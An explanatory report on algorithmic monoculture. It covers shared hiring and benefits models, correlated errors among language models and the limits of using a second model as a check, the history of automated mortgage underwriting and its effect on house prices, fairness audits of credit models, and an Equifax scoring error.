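Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 43.8% chance of hiring Maria, compared with 44.2% when both use recruiters. This is because the shared ranking puts Maria last 12.4% of the time, and then neither firm hires her. With two recruiters, the firm that hires second uses a separate ranking, so both firms miss her only 11.6% of the time.

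The loss is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is good enough. If the algorithm ranked Maria first 62% of the time, the firms would do better sharing it than using recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice must be better, on average, than its runner-up. A firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. These conditions are plausible but don't always hold, and in one of the paper's examples, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. In another example, the firms lose about 4% of the value of their hires.

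Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if firms choose freely between shared and private rankings, the best possible set of hires is worth at most twice what they actually get. The result assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

The effect arises because firms compete for the same people. Two benefits agencies don't compete for claimants, so a model that makes each agency more accurate also makes them more accurate overall.

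### Rejected once, rejected everywhere

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman are more concerned about the people a shared model turns away. If one employer's recruiter misjudges you, you can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same model, you will face the same mistake each time. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), Creel and Hellman consider this "systemic exclusion" unfair even when the model is accurate overall.

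*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells a case from a book by Cathy O'Neil. Kyle Behm applied for one job after another and was always rejected. He eventually learned that the employers all used the same algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

Separate models could have a similar effect if they share components, such as training data. Bommasani, Creel and others examined this possibility in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) and called the result "outcome homogenization".

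Bommasani, Bana and colleagues later tested the idea on 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers. All the applicants played online games designed by the company pymetrics, whose algorithms used the results to recommend people for each position. On average, the algorithms rejected 42% of applications. If rejections were independent and equally likely for every position, about 3% of applicants to four positions would be rejected for all four. The actual figure was 10%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten.

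This is partly because people could play the games only once every 330 days, so the same results counted towards many applications. In a simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

But even independent recruiters would all reject some of the same people, because some applicants suit few jobs, and the researchers' baseline doesn't allow for this. They point to an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, where rejections were about as independent as their baseline predicts. However, that experiment was designed to make the applicants equally appealing, so it can't show how often independent employers would agree about real people. The pymetrics figures therefore probably overstate the effect of sharing a supplier.

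The study also found that an auditor of a shared supplier can miss racial gaps in individual positions by pooling every employer's data. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of those rates is 0.90, and US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But when the researchers checked each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant amount in about 11% of positions. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

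### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 hiring result) think the critics exaggerate the danger. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs, one at each of 90 firms, and all the firms use the same ranking. The first firm hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on until ten people are left without jobs. Ten would also be left without jobs if the firms used 90 different rankings. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the firms can't all hire the same person.

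Sharing a model does change who misses out. Hedden and Raghavan find that it can make the exclusion of an entire group, such as people of one race, more likely, less likely or equally likely, depending on what we assume about the algorithms. One algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 are to be all biased against it. But they point out that people can miss out under separate rankings without coming last in any of them. If every firm ranks you second and each has a different favourite, you won't get a job.

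This argument is about groups in which no one gets a job, and such groups are very rare. A more realistic danger is a bias that reduces a group's chances by, say, a third. A shared algorithm would apply that bias to every job, while the biases of separate algorithms might partly cancel out.

Creel also argues that people deserve a chance to have a human read their application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this does most people little good unless it changes who gets the job. They also doubt that the same people would stay unemployed year after year if employers shared an algorithm, because a decent algorithm would consider new qualifications and recent work.

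A shared model may even make discrimination easier to detect, because the results depend on a single ranking rather than on how 90 rankings interact and which firm hires first. The pymetrics study partly supports this, since one supplier's records let researchers examine 156 employers, although they had to negotiate access.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of combined judgment more seriously. Separate algorithms may detect different strengths, so the firms together have more information than any one algorithm provides. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates of each candidate's quality hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate.

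But firms did best when they shared the average of all the separate estimates, called an ensemble. An ensemble gives every firm the same ranking, so it is still a monoculture, but it recovers the judgment lost when firms all rely on a single estimate. However, someone has to keep producing the separate estimates. If they come from hiring managers, the firms still have to pay all the managers, which removes much of the reason to automate.

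A shared model may also stop firms from learning. If it underrates an unusual candidate, no firm hires them, so no one finds out that the model was wrong. Hedden and Raghavan call this perhaps the most compelling objection, although they think some experimentation would reduce the problem.

### Does the reply work for loans and benefits?

The argument about 90 jobs works only if the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. But they accept that the argument fails if each institution approves everyone above a set score, because more people then get approved by at least one institution when the models differ.

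Suppose someone applies to four banks that work this way, and each bank has an illustrative 10% chance of misjudging them:

| | Four models with independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| All four refuse a reliable borrower | 0.01% | 10% |
| At least one approves an unreliable borrower | 34% | 10% |

Separate models almost eliminate the risk that every bank refuses a reliable borrower, but they also give an unreliable borrower four chances to be approved by mistake.

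The reply is weaker for benefits. When the law entitles every qualifying claimant to a payment, refusing one doesn't free up money for another, so a shared fault can increase the total number of people who go without.

A claimant refused in Michigan can't apply in Ohio instead, so it would be little help if Ohio used a different model. Sharing a model matters more when one family depends on several programmes. Suppose a family qualifies for unemployment benefit, food assistance and help with rent, and each programme wrongly refuses 5% of the people who qualify. If the errors are independent, about one such family in 8,000 will lose all three. If the programmes share a model that wrongly refuses the same families each time, it could be one in 20. The average number of wrong refusals is the same in both cases, but a family that loses all three at once may lose its home.

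### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying models from different suppliers helps only if the models fail on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the models had picked the same wrong answer:

| Set of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
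|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models, even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models rate résumés and simulated a market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. If all the employers had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have got none.

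Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The correlation stayed almost the same after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

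These models are now old. The 0.77 figure probably also makes them look more alike than they were, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they have never spoken to each other. The figure for people comes from other research, so the comparison may not be fair.

The multiple-choice results have a related problem, in that two models may fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both sets of results and found that most of the apparent similarity disappeared once they allowed for difficulty. Some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to judge difficulty by how many models failed a question, so questions affected by a blind spot shared by all the models would also look hard. They conclude that the data can't settle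 which explanation is right.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models to choose the better of two answers to a question, using pairs for which the preferred answer was already known. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Adjusting for difficulty, using the results of smaller models, hardly changed the correlation among leading models on one dataset and reduced it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Difficulty therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the overlap, at least on this task.

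They also estimated how many independent judges a group of models is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this measure, the three leading models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five smaller models, each prompted in two ways, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5.

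### Using a second model as a check

An agency might hope to catch its model's mistakes by running every claim through a second model and sending disagreements to a person. If the two models are equally accurate, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

p + ρ(1 − p)

where p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation. For the invented agency, with a million decisions and a 5% error rate, this gives:

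| Correlation | Mistakes the second model exposes | Mistakes both models make | Error rate when the models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 0.3% |
| 0.21 | about 37,500 | about 12,500 | 1.3% |
| 0.56 | 20,900 | 29,100 | 3.0% |

Even in the bottom row, the second model is useful. Each model is wrong in half of the disagreements, so at $50 a review the agency pays $100 for each of the first model's mistakes it finds, compared with $1,000 by searching at random. This cost doesn't depend on the correlation. But at a correlation of 0.56, the check finds only 42% of those mistakes, and an official who assumed the models were independent would think the agreed decisions were ten times more reliable than they are.

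These correlations come from other tasks, so the agency would need to measure its own. In a random sample of 1,000 claims, it could expect the first model to make about 50 mistakes, and it could count how many the second model repeats. With only 50 mistakes, the margin of error on that share would be as much as 14 percentage points. The check misses a repeated mistake whether the models share a blind spot or the claim is just hard, but the cause matters when the agency decides what to do next. Another supplier's model may avoid the blind spot but is less likely to help with claims that are hard for everyone.

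Asking the same model again is usually a weaker check than asking a different one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors on estimation questions had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Even a different type of software may not provide an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automated judge.

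Song (2026) tested this kind of check in *When Does a Second Model Help?* by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work found 42.7% of them. One review by that model plus one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. But this combination wasn't clearly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original one. The study is small, and Song could not verify some of the records for the original model.

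Correlated errors also distort AI grading. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading weaker models tends to overstate their accuracy, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### What would more diversity cost?

Institutions could deliberately use different models. This would make it more likely that at least one institution has a faulty model, but much less likely that all of them do. Suppose any model that five agencies buy has a 20% chance of a serious hidden fault. If they all buy the same model, there is a 20% chance that all five have the fault. If they buy five different models whose faults are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one agency has a faulty model, but only a 0.03% chance that all five do.

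Using different models also means more audits. At about $360,000 each, five separate audits would cost $1.8 million, while one audit sized for all five million decisions would cost about $560,000. Using different models may also reduce accuracy. If the best model is wrong on 5% of claims and the other four are wrong on 6%, using all five instead of only the best adds 40,000 wrong decisions a year.

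Combining models may not avoid this trade-off. When Hossain and colleagues added smaller models to a group of six leading ones, the group's effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of the larger group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed group did better.

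Making one model approach a problem in different ways is cheaper, but the gains may be modest. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models write precise descriptions of what a program should do. When both descriptions in a pair were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they were in the same formal language and 21.9% if they were in different ones. On a harder set of problems, the figure fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Hossain and colleagues found that varying the style of the prompt made no difference on their main dataset.

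Creel's preferred remedy is for each employer to add some randomness to its screening. This may be reasonable when candidates are almost equally good, but it makes little sense for benefits. If the invented agency reversed 2% of its decisions at random, it would fix 1,000 mistakes and create 19,000 new ones. It would do better to assign claims at random to one of two good models. Each model would receive similar claims, so a large difference in their refusal rates would suggest that at least one had a problem. But the agency would have to audit both models, and some claimants' results would depend on which model they got.

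Jain and colleagues argue that institutions should differ in the qualities they judge people by, not only in the software they use, so that someone who does badly on one test has other routes to success. Employers and colleges could do this, but a benefits agency has to apply the criteria set by law.

Developers could also train models to fail on different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to produce several accurate models from one dataset while limiting the chance that they all misjudge the same person. The simplest method is to train each model on separate data. If each model trained this way has a 20% chance of misjudging a particular person, the chance that three of them all misjudge that person is only 0.8%. But this takes three times as much data, or each model learns from a third as much and may be less accurate.

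Retraining on the same data can also help if the mistake came from randomness in training, but not if the data contain nobody like the person. Suppose one claimant in 10,000 belongs to an unusual group. A dataset of 10,000 claims has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on it may make the same mistake. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 46,000 claims. An agency that rents a language model can't make these changes itself, because the supplier controls the training.

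## What has lending shown about replacing human judgment with models?

American mortgage lenders began handing underwriting to two shared computer systems in the mid-1990s, so researchers have had time to study what happened to the loans and the housing market. One of the systems predicted missed payments far better than people did. It may also have raised house prices, an effect that testing its predictions could not have revealed.

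### From underwriters to automated systems

An underwriter decides whether a lender should make a loan. In the early 1990s, most American underwriters followed guidelines from lenders or from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The guidelines set limits, such as allowing borrowers to spend no more than about 36% of their income on debt payments. Underwriters used their own judgment on applications that broke one limit but looked strong otherwise.

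Some lenders first tried to make computers imitate human underwriters. Countrywide, for example, built a system by observing how expert underwriters made decisions. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen call this approach a dead end in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*. It made underwriting faster and more consistent, but its builders hadn't considered whether the underwriters were right. Few borrowers default, so one underwriter sees too few defaults to learn how much a poor credit history matters compared with a small down payment.

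Freddie Mac analysed records of past loans to see which borrowers had defaulted. Borrowers with credit scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those with scores above 660. Down payment size also mattered a great deal. But the share of income going on debt payments, which underwriters had watched closely, predicted very little. Foote and colleagues explain that people often default when they lose income and can't sell the house for what they owe. Someone who loses their job can't make the payments, whether these used to take 30% of their income or 45%.

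Freddie Mac put these lessons into a one-page worksheet that added points for risk and subtracted them for strengths. A loan with 15 points or fewer passed. Foote and colleagues work through three hypothetical loans:

| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down payment | 10% (0) | 10% (0) | 0.5% (+13) |
| Credit score | Over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) | Over 790 (−16) |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Over 50.5% (+30) | Below 32.6% (0) | 50.5% (+18) |
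| Savings, in months of payments | 2–3 (0) | 2–3 (0) | 5 (−6) |
| Interest rate | Fixed (0) | Fixed (0) | Adjustable (+6) |
| Total | 14, passes | 17, fails | 15, passes |

An underwriter who applied the old income limit would have objected to loans A and C.

In 1995 Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector, which applied statistical rules by computer. Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter, which at first only automated the company's existing manual rules. Loan Prospector marked most applications "accept" or "caution", and a person had to underwrite those marked "caution". The Minneapolis Fed said in 1996 that automation would handle the clear cases and leave underwriters more time for the borderline ones.

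Foote and colleagues cite the case of Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted a mortgage on a $105,500 home. The payments would take nearly 45% of her income, and many lenders would have turned her down. With automated underwriting, she got approval in three days.

### A contest over 1,000 loans

In 1995 Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 mortgages from a major lender through a programme for lower-income buyers. Underwriters had approved all of the loans in 1993 and 1994, but Freddie Mac's quality-control staff thought the loans looked riskier than its guidelines allowed. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours. Human underwriters then took six months to review all 1,000. The worksheet and the reviewers each passed about half the loans, but often not the same ones.

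Freddie Mac then followed the loans to see whether the worksheet or the reviewers had been more accurate. In the first three years, loans that failed the worksheet ended in foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed, and their borrowers fell 30 days behind nine times as often. Loans that the reviewers failed did about as well as those they passed. Foote and colleagues quote John Straka's conclusion that the six-month review did "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

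In a 2002 article, Susan Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn extended the contest to Loan Prospector. They rescored the loans with emulations of its 1995 and 2000 versions, and checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003) reprint the results in *Automated Underwriting*. In this table, a delinquency rate of 1 is the average for all the loans:

| Human reviewers | Loan Prospector | Share of loans, 1995 version | Delinquency rate | Share of loans, 2000 version | Delinquency rate |
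|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Caution | Accept | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Accept | Caution | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

The reviewers and the 1995 version disagreed about nearly half the loans. Loans that only the system accepted were as safe as those that both accepted, while loans that only the reviewers accepted did slightly worse than those that neither accepted. If 10% of all the loans fell 90 days behind (an illustrative figure), about 4 of the 208 loans that only the system accepted would be among them, compared with 48 of the 275 that only the reviewers accepted.

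Freddie Mac supplied the data, employed the authors and sold the system, so it had an interest in a good result. Still, a favourable choice of method would not easily explain an eightfold difference in delinquency.

It is less clear how far the result applies to other loans, because the test includes only loans that underwriters had already approved. The underwriters may have rejected the worst applicants for the same warning signs that the reviewers later looked for, leaving the reviewers little to find. The 2000 version's result is also weaker evidence than the 1995 version's, because Freddie Mac developed the later version after most of these loans had been running for years.

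Freddie Mac approved more people as it grew more confident in the system. The 1995 version accepted 45% of these loans and the 2000 version accepted 87%. The loans that the 2000 version accepted still had a lower delinquency rate (0.70) than the much smaller number that the reviewers accepted (1.04).

### What the new rules did to house prices

Lenders adopted the systems slowly, using them for less than a quarter of eligible loans in the first half of 1997. A refinancing boom then made automation more attractive, and the share rose to just over 60% by 2001. In 2023 the two companies' systems handled about two-thirds of new US mortgages.

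Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, examine how automated underwriting affected borrowing and house prices. Automation changed both the speed of underwriting and the rules. To separate the two effects, they compare the first lenders to use Loan Prospector with the first to use Desktop Underwriter. Both groups could process loans faster, but only Loan Prospector came with new rules, so a difference that appeared between the groups after adoption should be due to the rules.

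Lenders seem to have decided whether to use Loan Prospector mainly based on whether they already sold their loans to Freddie Mac or to Fannie Mae. That makes this comparison more reliable than it would be if lenders that already planned to lend more had picked Loan Prospector.

The paper's May 2026 revision estimated that adopting Loan Prospector raised lending at high loan-to-income ratios by about 10%, compared with Desktop Underwriter lenders in the same ZIP code. The December 2025 version, *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, estimated 17%, counting loans of more than 2.5 times the borrower's income. The increase occurred at all income levels. A 1996 press report described Loan Prospector accepting people whose debt payments took as much as 72% of their income, twice the usual limit.

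The gain in speed was modest. Automation cut the average time from application to closing by about four days.

To measure the effect on house prices, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculated the share of each ZIP code's 1993 lending that came from the early Loan Prospector lenders, who did not yet have the system. Where this share was 4.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, house prices rose by an extra 1.8% over three years. In the December version, they also followed prices for longer and found an extra 3.9% rise by 2000. Before the lenders adopted the system, prices in these areas had not been rising faster than elsewhere.

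That is a large effect for lenders with such a small share of the market. Part of the reason may be their rapid growth. According to the December version, they more than doubled their lending relative to the early Desktop Underwriter lenders between 1993 and 1996, although some of this business may have come from competitors. Rising prices may also have led buyers to expect further rises and pay more. When the researchers compared only ZIP codes close to one another, the effect was smaller, at 0.7% by 1996 and 1.8% by 2000. They note that this comparison probably understates the effect, because buyers priced out of one area can look in the next.

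House prices and lending in different counties also became more correlated. The December version implies that the correlation between two counties' house-price growth would rise by 0.16 if a lender with 10% of the market in one county and a different lender with 10% in the other both started using Loan Prospector. Few pairs of counties had nearly this much exposure to the early adopters, so a more typical increase was about 0.006.

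Desktop Underwriter had a similar effect on correlation, even though its early version used Fannie Mae's old rules. Underwriters had applied those rules with some discretion, which automation removed. Lenders may also have begun to apply the rules to loans they didn't plan to sell to Fannie Mae. So a system can make separate lenders act more alike even if it introduces no new policy.

### Did automated underwriting cause the housing boom?

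The December version estimates that the two systems could explain about half of the growth in house prices between 1993 and 2005, or about a fifth without the effect of buyers' expectations. This assumes every later adopter affected prices as much as the early ones did, and that lenders across the country could fund the extra loans. The evidence comes from fewer than 30 early adopters, so this is a big extrapolation. The May 2026 revision says only that the technology could have played a role in the early stages of the boom.

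Foote and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the boom of the 2000s to widespread optimism about house prices, and consider the technology's effect on the overall market modest. They argue that looser income limits should mostly help people whose incomes are low compared with the loans they want, so mortgages should grow fastest among lower-income borrowers. This happened in the 1990s, when the link between income and mortgage size weakened. Young people with some college education, who could expect their incomes to rise, became much more likely to own homes. But in the 2000s, average mortgages grew proportionally across all income levels.

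Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that the new rules let people at all income levels borrow more, so growth in borrowing across all incomes doesn't rule out an effect. They also say that Foote and colleagues assumed lenders adopted the technology immediately. Its actual spread in the late 1990s better fits the timing of the national rise in prices.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's comparison between lenders makes their local result more convincing than anything national trends could show. Their evidence about the national boom is much weaker. The two explanations are compatible, since people who expect prices to rise can bid more if lenders let them borrow more. In an earlier version of *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018) similarly suggested that the technology may have helped the boom grow by making it easier for borrowers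 and lenders to act on their optimism.

### Why the accuracy test could not show this

Gates, Perry and Zorn rescored 1,000 loans to predict which borrowers would fall behind on their payments in the housing market of the time. The borrowers already had their mortgages, and 1,000 loans were far too few to affect house prices. But using the same rules for a large share of all mortgages could change the market.

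The risk of a mortgage depends on the price of the house. Suppose a family borrows $180,000 to buy a $200,000 home and then loses its income. If the home's value has risen to $220,000, the family can sell it and repay the loan. If the value has fallen to $160,000, a sale won't cover the debt, and the family may well default, even though its finances are the same in both cases.

If a model leads many lenders to lend more and this pushes house prices up, more families in trouble will be able to sell their homes. Defaults will fall for a while, and the model will look better than it did in testing. If prices later drop, defaults will rise among borrowers of every kind. Suppose the model gives one group of borrowers a 2% risk and another a 6% risk, and a fall in prices triples both. The model would still pass a test of how well it ranks borrowers, even as lenders lost three times as much as they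 expected.

Testing more loans wouldn't solve this, because they would all come from the same market. Researchers have to compare places where lenders use the model heavily with places where they don't. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could do so only because the two systems began with different rules and lenders had chosen between them for reasons that had little to do with local house prices.

### How auditors check a credit score

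Audits of credit-scoring models usually begin by measuring predictive power, often with the AUC, or "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a riskier score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, counting a tie as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin flip has an AUC of 0.5.

The contest over the 1,000 loans gives a rough example if "accept" and "caution" are treated as a two-value score. Assuming again that 10% of the loans fell 90 days behind, the AUC was about 0.49 for the human reviewers and about 0.70 for the 1995 version of Loan Prospector.

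Lenders have to wait years to find out whether a borrower will repay, whereas a reviewer at a benefits agency can work out today whether a claimant qualified. Lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, just as employers never find out about good candidates whom a model underrated.

**Calibration by group.** A model is calibrated if borrowers default about as often as it predicts. Among those with a predicted risk of 5%, for example, about 5% should default. Auditors check this separately for different groups. Suppose the white borrowers with a predicted risk of 5% default 5% of the time, but the Black borrowers with the same predicted risk default only 3% of the time. The model is overstating the risk of Black borrowers, and the lender is probably refusing some who are safer than white borrowers it accepts.

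Gates and colleagues checked Loan Prospector's 2002 scores on loans from 1996 and 1997 and found that the system ranked households well within each income group. Among low- and moderate-income households, 17.9% of the riskiest tenth fell 90 days behind, compared with 0.16% of the safest tenth. Among other households, the figures were 15.1% and 0.03%. These results don't establish that the scores were calibrated across the two groups, because the researchers divided each group into tenths separately. The riskiest tenth of one group may have had different scores from the riskiest tenth of the other. To test calibration, they would have had to compare households with the same score.

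Auditors also compare how often each group gets approved. Gates and colleagues rescored applications from 2002 with several versions of Loan Prospector. The 1995 version would have accepted about 52% of low- and moderate-income households and a little over 70% of others. The 2002 version accepted 83% and 90%, which raised the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates from a little over 0.7 to 0.92.

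The results are less encouraging for the households that the system didn't accept. The 2002 version left out 17% of low- and moderate-income households and 10% of others. Both shares were far lower than under the 1995 version, but poorer households were still more than one and a half times as likely to be left out. An auditor who compares only the shares accepted can make the system look much fairer than one who compares only the shares left out.

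For most loans other than mortgages, US rules also generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race. Auditors have to estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error to every comparison between racial groups.

**Less discriminatory alternatives.** If approval rates differ, auditors look for another model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. They can remove inputs, change how much weight the model gives them, or train new versions with a penalty for differences between groups. An illustrative search might produce these results:

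| Model | AUC | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.800 | 0.75 |
| Alternative A | 0.798 | 0.84 |
| Alternative B | 0.770 | 0.93 |

Alternative A narrows the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. With 20,000 test loans and 1,000 defaults, the margin of error on each AUC would be about ±0.017. Comparing the models on the same borrowers is more precise, but a difference of 0.002 could still easily be due to chance. Alternative B would probably cost the lender a significant amount of money, and the test can't measure how much a fairer result is worth.

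Staff may override the model by approving people it would refuse or refusing people it would approve. Auditors should check whether these overrides improve decisions and whether some groups benefit from them more than others. If staff make exceptions mostly for white applicants, the lender can discriminate even if the model is fair.

The 1,000-loan contest suggests that overrides can also make predictions worse. If Freddie Mac had let the reviewers overrule the 1995 system, they would have added loans with a delinquency rate of 1.75 and removed loans with a rate of 0.21. But the reviewers and the system used the same kind of paperwork. Overrides may work better when staff have information the model lacks, such as that a missed payment on the applicant's record is a mistake.

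### What audits of lenders have found

Upstart, an online lender, considers applicants' education as well as their credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared the loans Upstart offered to hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over a five-year loan than a graduate of New York University.

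Upstart then agreed with that group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm found lower approval rates for Black applicants. It also identified an alternative model that would reduce the gap, but Upstart objected that the alternative was less accurate. When the monitorship ended in 2024, the two sides had measured the trade-off in detail but still disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

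The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, reported similar problems at other lenders in January 2025. Its examiners found that some credit card lenders' scoring models produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. Some models used more than 1,000 inputs. Using freely available software, the examiners built alternative models that appeared to reduce the gaps while predicting about as well, which suggests that the lenders could have done the same at modest cost.

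In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had not tested its models for unfair differences between groups, and that one model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general also objected that Earnest had trained models on its underwriters' discretionary decisions. Like the early mortgage systems that copied underwriters, such models can learn people's prejudices and mistakes along with their skill.

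The legal basis for this kind of audit has become less secure. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can break the law by using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than others, if it has no good business reason for the rule or could meet its needs with a less harmful one. Federal regulators long applied this doctrine under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all lending. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to give such cases low priority, and in November the CFPB proposed regulations stating that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact.

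The proposal concerned only that Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. States can also enforce their own laws. Intentional discrimination remains illegal under both federal Acts.

### The Equifax error

All these checks examine how a model turns information about people into scores. They would not have caught a 2022 error at Equifax, a company that keeps Americans' credit records and sells scores based on them.

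The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) explains what went wrong. On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates facts about people's credit histories and uses them to produce scores. Some of these facts depend on the date. After the change, the server worked them out from a fixed date instead of the current one. Suppose a woman paid a credit card bill 60 days late in January 2019. In March 2022 the server should have counted this as 38 months ago. If the fixed date had been January 2020, the server would have counted it as 12 months ago, and she would have looked like someone with a recent problem. (These dates are illustrative.)

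The error lasted a little over three weeks, until April 8. By Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including about 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have been offered worse loan terms as a result. It found that Equifax had put "test code" into its live system. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

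Equifax also sold some of the miscalculated data to customers, whose own scoring models may then have produced wrong results. A lender could have audited its model thoroughly, found nothing wrong, and still misjudged applicants because of a mistake on Equifax's server.

The people affected had little chance of noticing. The late payment in the example was on the woman's record with the right date, so she could have read her whole credit report without finding a mistake to dispute.

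In the same month, a different coding error at Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. This one was harder to undo because it had changed the stored records. Equifax fixed the code on April 12 but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup, it found another 10,000 duplicates, some of which may have dated back to January 2020.

An auditor who tested the scoring formula during those three weeks would have entered correct facts about each borrower and got correct scores back, because the formula had not changed and still predicted default just as well. To find the error, the auditor would have had to run the raw credit records through the server Equifax was using. Scoring the same records with the old and new code would have revealed the problem before any lender saw a wrong score.

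## How do banks control the risk of relying on models?

Besides scoring credit, banks use models to estimate how much money to set aside for bad loans, look for money laundering, and predict losses in a market crash. They control the risk of relying on these models through model risk management, which means listing, testing and monitoring the models and limiting how staff use them.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the main US guidance on managing the risk of relying on models. It followed a financial crisis in which banks' models had underestimated how many investments could fail together. The guidance made it standard for large banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people who didn't build a model validate it, and continue checking it while it is in use. Validating a model means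 checking that it performs as expected and finding its limits.

In April 2026 the two agencies and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps most of these ideas but gives each bank more freedom to decide how much checking a model needs.

### Scrutiny that rises with reliance

Under SR 26-2, how much a bank checks a model depends on how easily the model could be wrong and how much the bank relies on it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies call the first factor inherent risk, which is higher for models that are complex, make many assumptions or use poor data.

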